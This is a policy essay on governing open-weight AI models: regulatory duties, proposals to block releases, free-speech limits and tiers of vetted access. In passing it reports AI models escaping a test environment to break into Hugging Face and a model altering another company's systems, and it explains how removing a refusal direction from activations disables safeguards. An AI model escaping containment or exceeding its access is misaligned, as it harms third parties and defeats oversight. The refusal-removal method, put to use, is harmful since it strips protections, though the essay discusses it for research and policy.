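China regulates generative AI mainly as a service. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for the content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the Chinese public. They clearly cover a chatbot run by Moonshot or Z.ai, but it is much less clear that they cover uploading weights for foreigners to download.

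Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. The government evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and security and "controllability" in the same speech. Webster takes this as a sign that officials want both and have not decided how to balance them.

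Webster thinks political dissent is an unlikely reason for a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Attacks on Chinese computer systems are a more plausible reason. Webster wrote a day before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than earlier open models. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so these stronger models did not lead to a general halt in releases. A Chinese developer still has less legal certainty than a European one, since the Chinese government can intervene without first passing a rule on open weights.

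### An American model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Fenwick, a hypothetical American company, has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In February 2027 it publishes the weights worldwide under the Apache 2.0 licence. The table shows its duties and how they would change if it had used four times as much compute.

| Rules | Duties at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
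|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; appoint an EU representative; meet all documentation, copyright and training-summary duties; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security | The same |
| California's SB 53 | None for this model | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish a report with risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use |
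| New York's RAISE Act | None for this model | Much the same as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, a filed statement and a share of the office's costs |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; the company may ask whether the model qualifies for the voluntary scheme | None; the same option |
| China's interim measures | Probably none for the upload; duties if Fenwick offers a service to the public in mainland China | The same |

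Fenwick's heaviest duties come from the EU, even if it has no office there. It should have notified the Commission before or during training, and the largest possible fine would be 3% of its turnover, or $60 million. In California and New York, Fenwick's revenue makes no difference because the model is below the compute threshold. Fenwick itself would have to train the model for more than another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cross it.

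Anyone who fine-tunes Fenwick's model would generally become a provider in the EU only if they used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to do so. Fenwick itself could argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission agreed, the open-source exemption would apply, and Fenwick's only remaining main duties under the AI Act would be the copyright policy and the training summary. If Fenwick replaced Apache 2.0 with a licence containing a $20 million hosting clause like Meta's, it would probably lose that exemption and still have to keep the documentation and appoint a representative.

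## Should a government be able to stop a release?

The EU, California and New York all let a developer publish weights without permission. Some people want to keep it that way, while others want governments to be able to block the most dangerous releases. The debate intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration then considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

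### Open by default, with monitoring

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study models with widely available weights. That July, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set indicators of risk, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

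That conclusion was about the models of 2024. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind, and they found hacking skills far beyond those of the open models NTIA studied. Someone who accepts NTIA's method would have to reconsider whether restrictions are warranted, but could still decide against them.

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July defending open release. They argue that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data, and give defenders models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They support testing, but oppose premature restrictions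 and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Whether the signatories could accept government action before a release depends on what counts as a demonstrated harm. They could if a laboratory test is enough, but if someone must first suffer the harm, the government could act only after the weights were public. NTIA's approach was clearer on this point because it allowed restrictions based on evidence of risk.

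Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that anyone can examine an open model, while only the developer's staff can examine a closed one. It also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which two OpenAI models carried out after escaping from a test environment. Keeping those models' weights private did not prevent the break-in.

The comparison with open-source software, which both Brookings and the letter's signatories make, works only in part. When a volunteer finds a bug in a program, the maintainers fix it and most users want the fix. But if a developer releases a new version of a model that can't write attack code, people who want attack code will keep the old version.

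Many signatories would gain from open release. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to models that others have trained, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. Others, such as Uber and Spotify, are potential customers who would benefit from lower prices. OpenAI also signed, although it keeps its best models closed. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued about a week earlier that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier.

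### The same duties for open and closed models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry campaign went too far. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that a developer should have to assess a model's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level whether or not it plans to publish the weights. He objects to the federal government's voluntary review, which apparently leaves open models out.

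MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test of the closed version 1.1, an outside testing company mistakenly gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would make little sense to exempt the newer model from tests that the older one needed simply because anyone would be able to run it.

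The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This reply is weak because a closed provider can monitor its fine-tuning service and cut off a customer, and distillation produces a different model that may be less capable. A better answer is to test the open model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

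Equal duties would also need enforcement, and MacCarthy accepts that this means banning models that fail. That brings the proposal close to a licensing system, even though it starts from treating all developers alike.

### Power to block a release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants that power written into law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers:

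- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse

The government could block a model only for presenting unacceptable risks in one of these areas. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

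Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws, including those in California and New York. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty in 2026.

Amodei applied this view to open weights in a statement for Anthropic in late July, after the company declined to sign the industry letter. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that a ban on Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposes restricting China's access to chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable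 models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined broader legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be especially hard to combine with open weights. A law can make a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one, but once the weights are public, any group with enough computing power can use them to do so immediately.

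Amodei's June essay would let the government block or reverse a release, but only blocking would work for open weights.

Identical tests could still produce very different results for open and closed models. If two models are equally good at building attacks, the closed one might pass because its provider screens requests and suspends suspicious customers, while the open one would fail because it is tested without its removable safeguards. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That accusation is overstated for most models, which would be exempt or would pass. But for the most capable ones, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open release until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

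Anthropic has a commercial interest in this outcome because cheap open models compete with the closed models it sells access to. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic also sells to the US government and defence customers, and that AI companies which object to distillation have themselves faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. Amodei says the goal has never been to protect American companies from competition. The proposed tests would also apply to Anthropic's models, but the company can afford them and already runs many tests of its own.

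### Liability after harm

The fourth approach leaves developers free to publish and holds people legally responsible for the harm they cause. *Freedom First*, from the Advocates, an American group that campaigns for limited government, proposes identifying the specific harm and the responsible party, then applying existing law. Discrimination law already covers a biased hiring tool, and fraud law covers an AI system that cheats consumers. The group rejects any requirement to license or approve development in advance. Truth on the Market similarly argues that the US government's complaints about Chinese developers concern conduct, namely fraudulent access to closed models and chip smuggling, and have little to do with open weights.

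Liability does not require officials to predict which models are dangerous, and developers pay nothing for a harmless release. Liability works well when the defendant is easy to find, as with a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications.

Liability works much less well for anonymous misuse. In the South Korean breaches, the attacker was still unidentified weeks after the thefts came to light. The victims could try to sue the developer instead, but they would have to show that its carelessness caused their loss. A court may decide that the criminal, not the developer, was responsible. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences disclaim liability to users, but that is a poor defence against a victim who never accepted the licence.

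Very large harms create a further problem because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $2 billion releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $2 million. The developer therefore has far too little reason to be careful. Lawmakers could require insurance to cover the difference, but an insurer could then stop a release by refusing to cover the model, much as a regulator would.

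Liability may not be a lighter burden for open developers than pre-release approval. A developer with approval knows its legal position when it publishes, while one subject to liability could be sued years later over a copy it cannot change or withdraw. Liability suits well-funded companies with good lawyers and companies with too few assets to be worth suing.

### Wrong releases and wrong refusals

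Supporters of a blocking power stress that a wrong release, unlike a wrong refusal, cannot be corrected a month later. Opponents stress that a refusal withholds benefits every day it stands, and that those who lose out, such as a hospital that never gets a cheaper model, may never know.

Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might also add $100 billion in harm. If the only choices are to publish or refuse, publishing is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is below 1%.

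A test might catch 80% of dangerous models and never reject a safe one, but delay the release long enough to lose a tenth of the benefit. In that case, testing first is better than publishing at once when the chance of disaster is above about 0.13%, or one in 800. If the chance was above about 4.3% before the test, refusing even a model that passes is better, because the test misses too many dangerous ones.

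So a short mandatory test is easier to justify than an outright refusal, even if the test is imperfect. A test that often rejected safe models would be harder to justify. The $100 billion must also count only the harm that the release adds, which would be much smaller if people can already download an equally dangerous model.

Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. The signatories of the industry letter, who include the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, expect defenders to benefit. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. These claims can both be true, because software companies can fix a known flaw in days, but vaccinating a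 population takes much longer.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Brookings warns that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they may shape regulation to keep out competitors. Part of the concern is that a fixed testing cost adds proportionally more to a cheaper training run. If required tests cost $5 million, they would add about 7% to the cost of a $70 million training run and about 71% to the cost of a $7 million one.

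Exempting less capable models deals with most of this. A post from Anthropic's side of the debate, archived by The Code, argues that stricter tests at the frontier help challengers, including open-weight developers, because companies that are catching up face lighter tests. That is reasonable for a university or a small start-up, but an open developer that has nearly reached the frontier would face the full tests and might fail them because of its business model.

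Official discretion may be a greater danger than cost, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggests. According to The Next Web, the order restricted access by nationality, which was impractical on a shared cloud service, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggested that the order was a pretext for punishing a company that had annoyed officials. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said its only purpose was to keep people from a "cyber weapon".

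The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* says that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a model. Governments can evidently stop releases without a licensing law, but they may do so less fairly than they would with one. The shutdown supports Amodei's call for written limits on this power, but it also gives Amodei's opponents a reason to distrust whoever would hold it.

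Proposals from a leading company also face suspicion whatever their content. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Supporters of open-weight models have also kept lobbying. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models and said that companies across the economy benefit from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

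### If others publish anyway

A government that refuses a release can bind only the developers within its reach. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that an American ban on published weights would stop legitimate companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the files anyway. The Next Web points out that Anthropic used similar reasoning when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, objecting that other models already offered the capability that worried officials.

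MacCarthy compares this with the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, which makes guns harder to get. A ban on a dangerous model could likewise remove it from the main repositories and cloud services. The analogy is imperfect because one hidden copy of a model can become a million at almost no cost. But the largest models need servers that few individuals own, so losing access to ordinary cloud services would still hinder many people.

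The benefit of blocking a release depends on how far the model is ahead of existing open models. Refusing to let an American company publish a model no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro would prevent little harm. If the model is well ahead of every open one, a refusal would keep that capability from the public until another developer released an open model to match it. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to eight months, so a refusal by one country acting alone would probably amount to a delay of about that length, which helps only if defenders use the time.

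A longer delay would require other countries to cooperate. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. MacCarthy would allow only models that comply with US safety rules into the American market, which would give the US government something to bargain with.

### Are model weights speech?

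In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before any court has found it unlawful. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told NTIA during its inquiry that the government might have to adapt any rules on open models to these limits. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

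The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the software online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech, and that they gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review.

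*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The judges did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the version that machines run. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Later decisions gave more weight to what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said its practical function affects how far the government can regulate it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed.

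Weights look more like object code than source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to communicate, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also says the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although it regards limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

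Other lawyers start from what a language model produces. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because they are made from expression and are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are not really messages from one human to another, since the developer may reject them. It still accepts that some laws on model weights could be unconstitutional.

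The choice between these views determines how much the government would have to prove:

| How a court might see weights | Who supports this view | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Pure speech | The Lawfare article on language models as expression | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Partly expressive but functional | Nobody has settled this for weights; *Junger* and *Corley* treated code this way | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a rule that burdens little more speech than necessary |
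| Machine instructions without speech protection | Rozenshtein; Mark and Scher | A rational reason for the rule |

Preventing a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would count as a compelling interest. Under the two stricter standards, a government would also have to show that refusing this particular release helps prevent the harm, which would be harder. It would struggle to do that if people could already download an equally dangerous model from abroad.

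### What a licensing system would need

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is prudent because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system if it later decided that weights were speech.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court rejected a state's film censorship system and set out the standard procedural protections against censorship. The censor must go to court to stop a publication and must prove that the law allows the restraint. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. The *Bernstein* majority applied these requirements to encryption. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permit systems that don't consider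 the content of speech need not provide all of these protections, but officials must still follow clear standards that a court can review.

Under an open-weights law based on *Freedman*, a developer might submit its model to the agency 60 days before the planned upload and be free to publish if the agency did nothing. To stop the release, the agency would have to convince a judge that the model exceeded a published level of danger in one of Amodei's four areas. The judge could hear classified or dangerous details in private. The 60 days would also protect the public's interest, since a court cannot undo a release made while it is still deciding.

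The unpublished federal framework would be a poor basis for such a law because a judge would have no public standard to check an official's decision against.

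## What lies between a closed service and a public download, and who should qualify?

If a government stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer can still let outsiders send the model requests, retrain it or study its inner workings while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer decides which uses of the model to allow and can block the rest. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release, from models that only their developers can use to models whose weights, code and data are all public.

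### Seven levels of access

The levels below follow Solaiman's idea but separate some kinds of access that matter to researchers.

| Level | What a researcher can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered service | Send requests and study the answers | Filters, logs, accounts and the model itself |
| Service with fine-tuning | Also retrain the model and test the result | The same, plus which training data and retrained models to accept |
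| Access to internal activity | Also read, and perhaps change, the model's intermediate calculations | The weights, and which calculations to expose |
| Weights inside a secure facility | Run, alter and retrain the weights on supervised computers | Who enters, and what leaves |
| Weights under agreement to named users | Do the same on their own computers | The choice of recipients, and the right to sue them |
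| Delayed publication | Use one of the levels above, then everything after the release date | The date, and whether to go ahead at all |
| Full publication | Run, alter and share the model | The licence and the official version |

A filtered service is enough to study a model's biases or to look for ways around its safeguards. It also suits defenders who only want the model's help finding software flaws. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to the private notice that software makers get before a researcher publishes a flaw.

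Fine-tuning through a service gives researchers much of what they want from open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, whose customers bring their own data and control each step of the training while the company keeps the weights. The company acknowledges that a customer can do more harm by fine-tuning than through ordinary requests, but it can monitor the work and cancel an account. A provider has to test the retrained model as well as check the training data, because even harmless examples can weaken its safeguards.

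Access to internal activity means seeing the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Each layer turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. To study how a model refuses, researchers can average its activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the difference to length one. If r is the resulting direction and h is an activation, they can remove that direction from h:

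h′ = h − (h · r) r

Changing a model's activations can make it answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. Thinking Machines lists this among the findings that researchers could make only with open weights. A closed developer could support the same experiment by letting outsiders read and change activations, but anyone who can change them can also switch off the refusals. It is therefore much safer to let many people read activations than to let them change them.

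In a secure facility, researchers can do nearly anything with the weights except take them away. Staff can limit how much data leaves the building. At one gigabyte a day, smuggling out a model the size of Ergo's smallest version would take about 21 months. Staff also have to read what researchers take out, because the limit wouldn't stop a small file containing a working attack on a bank's software. This level of access is expensive and slow, but it lets outsiders test the worst that a modified version could do before anyone publishes the model.

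Giving weights to named users is a much bigger step than it looks, because the developer can then control the weights only by legal means. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 33% for 40 recipients and over 99% for 500. A hidden mark in each copy might identify the source of a leak, but it would not undo the leak.

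OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls. It released progressively larger versions before publishing the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. A delay gives defenders time only if they can use the model, or something like it, in the meantime. Since open models usually catch up within months, a developer that waits a year will often publish something its rivals have already matched. The release then adds little risk, but users also gain less from it.

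Another option is to publish a small model distilled from the frontier model. *Position* (2025), a paper on what it calls "analog" models, proposes requiring this of any laboratory that releases a frontier model. Researchers would study the small model and apply what they learned to the large one. This would help most with behaviour that the two models share, and much less with dangerous skills that appear only in the larger model, which regulators most want to understand.

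### Choosing the level by the evidence

Özcan and colleagues would base a model's level of access on how well its developer can show that it is safe. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. A wider group could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can use a model without getting its weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would keep the model to itself.

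Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for AI safety institutes such as AISI to develop with specialists in fields like chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Testers would look at what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. The developer could then present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a precise claim about the model. The claim might be that a novice with the retrained model is no more likely to complete a certain laboratory task than one without it.

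Developers would run the release process, the institutes would define the tests, and governments would turn the standards into policy and enforce them. This division of work is reasonable, but a law based on it would also have to settle who makes the final decision when a developer and an institute disagree. Özcan and colleagues describe Singapore's institute as more concerned with particular applications and Britain's as strongly committed to frontier safety, so the same model could be placed in different tiers in the two countries.

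The verified download is the weakest part of the scheme. Özcan and colleagues give the examples of dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which both give approved researchers access to sensitive health data. A leaked medical record mainly harms the person it describes, but anyone can use a leaked model to harm other people. Researchers who need the weights of a dangerous model should usually work with them in a secure facility. Downloads make more sense for models that are only slightly over the threshold, or for a few recipients who can protect the files as well as the developer does.

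Controlled access also costs more than publishing. A university can upload its model to Hugging Face for free, but a sandbox needs servers, staff and monitoring for as long as people use it. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to keep paying for this. For a small open developer, a tier that permits only sandbox access could have the same effect as a refusal unless a public body agreed to host the model.

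### Publication in return for antitrust protection

The schemes above hold developers back from publishing, but the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants to give closed developers a reason to publish. Companies may fear that joint work on security would violate antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would help keep this fear from deterring legitimate cooperation.

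In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose antitrust protection for laboratories that work with their rivals on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models. In return, a laboratory that claimed the protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its own models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that did not claim the protection could keep all its models closed.

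The schedule is meant to make open-weight releases predictable. American companies now publish weights when it suits them, so a business that builds on an American model cannot tell whether there will be a successor. Many businesses choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The institute objects that these models come from companies subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, and cites tests in which they were much easier to trick or hijack than American ones. It also says that the leading laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Under the trade, the laboratories would get more help protecting their frontier models from distillation in exchange for opening the models behind the frontier.

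Whether this is a good bargain depends on what the protection is worth. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If companies can already cooperate on security legally, they have little reason to give up weights for permission. If the exemption were broad enough to let them coordinate prices or release dates, the public could lose more competition at the frontier than it gained from open models. Congress could limit the protection to sharing information about attacks, stolen accounts and weaknesses in safeguards, but the narrower the protection is, the fewer weights companies will give up for it.

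The independent evaluation could reverse the usual incentive to score low on tests of dangerous skills. A developer that would rather stay closed has a reason to make its model look dangerous, because a failed evaluation would let it keep the antitrust protection without publishing. Congress could address this by ending the protection for any developer that published nothing for, say, 18 months. A developer whose newest model failed could still publish an older or smaller one that passed.

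The word "capable" also needs a definition. Without one, a company could meet its commitment with a small model of little use. Lawmakers could require each release to score within a set margin of the laboratory's best closed model from a year earlier, as long as the release passed the risk evaluation. This would suit the institute's aim of a strong American alternative to Chinese models, but it would do little for researchers who want to study the newest systems.

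### How vetting works

Every level of access between a public service and full publication requires someone to decide who qualifies. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has a detailed public procedure for making such decisions. It covers data held by very large platforms and search engines, not model weights, but the conflict is similar because outsiders want to study a company's product using material the company would rather keep private.

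Under Article 40 of the Act, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. They must show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against those risks. They must also explain how they will protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A regulator that wants to withdraw a researcher's access must first let the researcher respond.

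AI companies run their own trusted-access programmes, which are faster and leave nearly all the decisions to the company. These programmes usually give approved users a less restricted service rather than the weights. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who provide more proof of identity can apply for higher tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. Anthropic was more selective and gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

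**Identity** is the easiest check to automate. Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona, to collect a picture of the applicant's identity document and a selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company does not store the images itself but can look at them, for example when someone appeals. This check makes it harder for a suspended user to come back under another name, but it does not show what an applicant intends to do.

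**Affiliation and purpose** are meant to fill that gap. Applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme describe their organisation and their security work, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. OpenAI's biology programme goes further and requires the research purpose to fit the institution's mission. Customers may use the programme only for the research in their approved application. A reviewer can check that a virology institute exists and employs the applicant much more easily than whether one of its employees has a second purpose.

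**Security** conditions cover what happens after approval. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to have controls against misuse by their own staff and to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. Anthropic generally requires cyber users to let it retain their data to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. Monitoring lets a provider correct a bad approval, which it could not do after handing over the weights. But monitoring can also exclude defenders who handle confidential material, such as the passwords Hugging Face had to protect after its break-in.

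The company programmes fall furthest behind the EU procedure on **appeals**. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's biology access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the programme's terms provide no appeal. A company needs to be able to cut off a suspicious user immediately, but it could give its reasons afterwards and have a different person review the decision.

The speed of granting access varies a great deal. Anthropic aims to answer cyber applications within two business days. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher about three hours later, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). This is a single example, and a well-documented professional is likely to be easy to approve. Access to biology models has expanded more slowly. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research,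 in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States (heise online, *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*). It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide nearly five months later, on 11 September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

Researchers without special access may be unable to use a model for their work in the meantime. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards in August, and by its own count the system then switched to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). But it still switched for virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional research, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic promised to solve this through trusted access for vetted researchers.

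### Who gets left out

All these procedures favour people who work for established institutions. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, and a separate scheme, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic accepts individuals into its cyber programme, but only at the level it calls Defense. People who use Claude through the programming tool Cursor could not apply on an individual plan, according to a reply in the support thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*.

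AppSec Santa's impression from the early approvals was that Anthropic looked for public work connected with a specific organisation, such as published reports, conference talks or a security firm with customers. A student or a volunteer who quietly maintains widely used software has none of these. Z.ai said it had such defenders in mind when it published GLM-5.3. If careful developers make access too hard, these defenders will use the open model, which requires no vetting.

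It is reasonable to ask that applicants for weights or a virus-design tool have an institution behind them. A university or hospital can supervise its staff, run a biosafety committee, discipline someone who breaks the rules and pay for damage. OpenAI's biology customers generally have to cover the company's costs if someone misuses their access and a third party makes a claim, which a two-person laboratory could hardly promise.

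Requiring affiliation with a research organisation is excessive for less dangerous access. The Digital Services Act waives this requirement for researchers who only want data that is already publicly accessible on a platform, though most of the other conditions still apply. For a monitored service that helps people find flaws in their own code, an AI company could accept a record of fixed bugs or a recommendation from two approved researchers instead of an affiliation. The cost of access is an easier barrier to address. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to security teams and also pays the access costs of vetted biodefence developers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports.

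Company vetting also creates a conflict of interest that more funding would not fix. The developer chooses who may examine its own product, and it can turn down a critic without giving a reason. The company can reasonably keep deciding which defenders get access, because it is offering them a tool. But an outside body, such as AISI or a regulator with the powers that national authorities have under the Digital Services Act, should decide who gets access to check the company's safety claims. Approved researchers would still need legal protection for what they find and publish.

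### When the check has to cover everyone

Even small error rates affect many people in a large programme. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a less restricted cyber service and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else would let in 10 criminals and turn away about 2,000 legitimate users. If the provider monitors the service, it has a second chance to catch those 10. If approved applicants received the weights instead, any one of the 10 could publish the model.

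The 2,000 wrong refusals are a stronger reason to allow appeals than to reject vetting. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work, which a company with 100,000 customers in such a programme could afford.

The government order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 exposed a different weakness. Anthropic had released both versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the government told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

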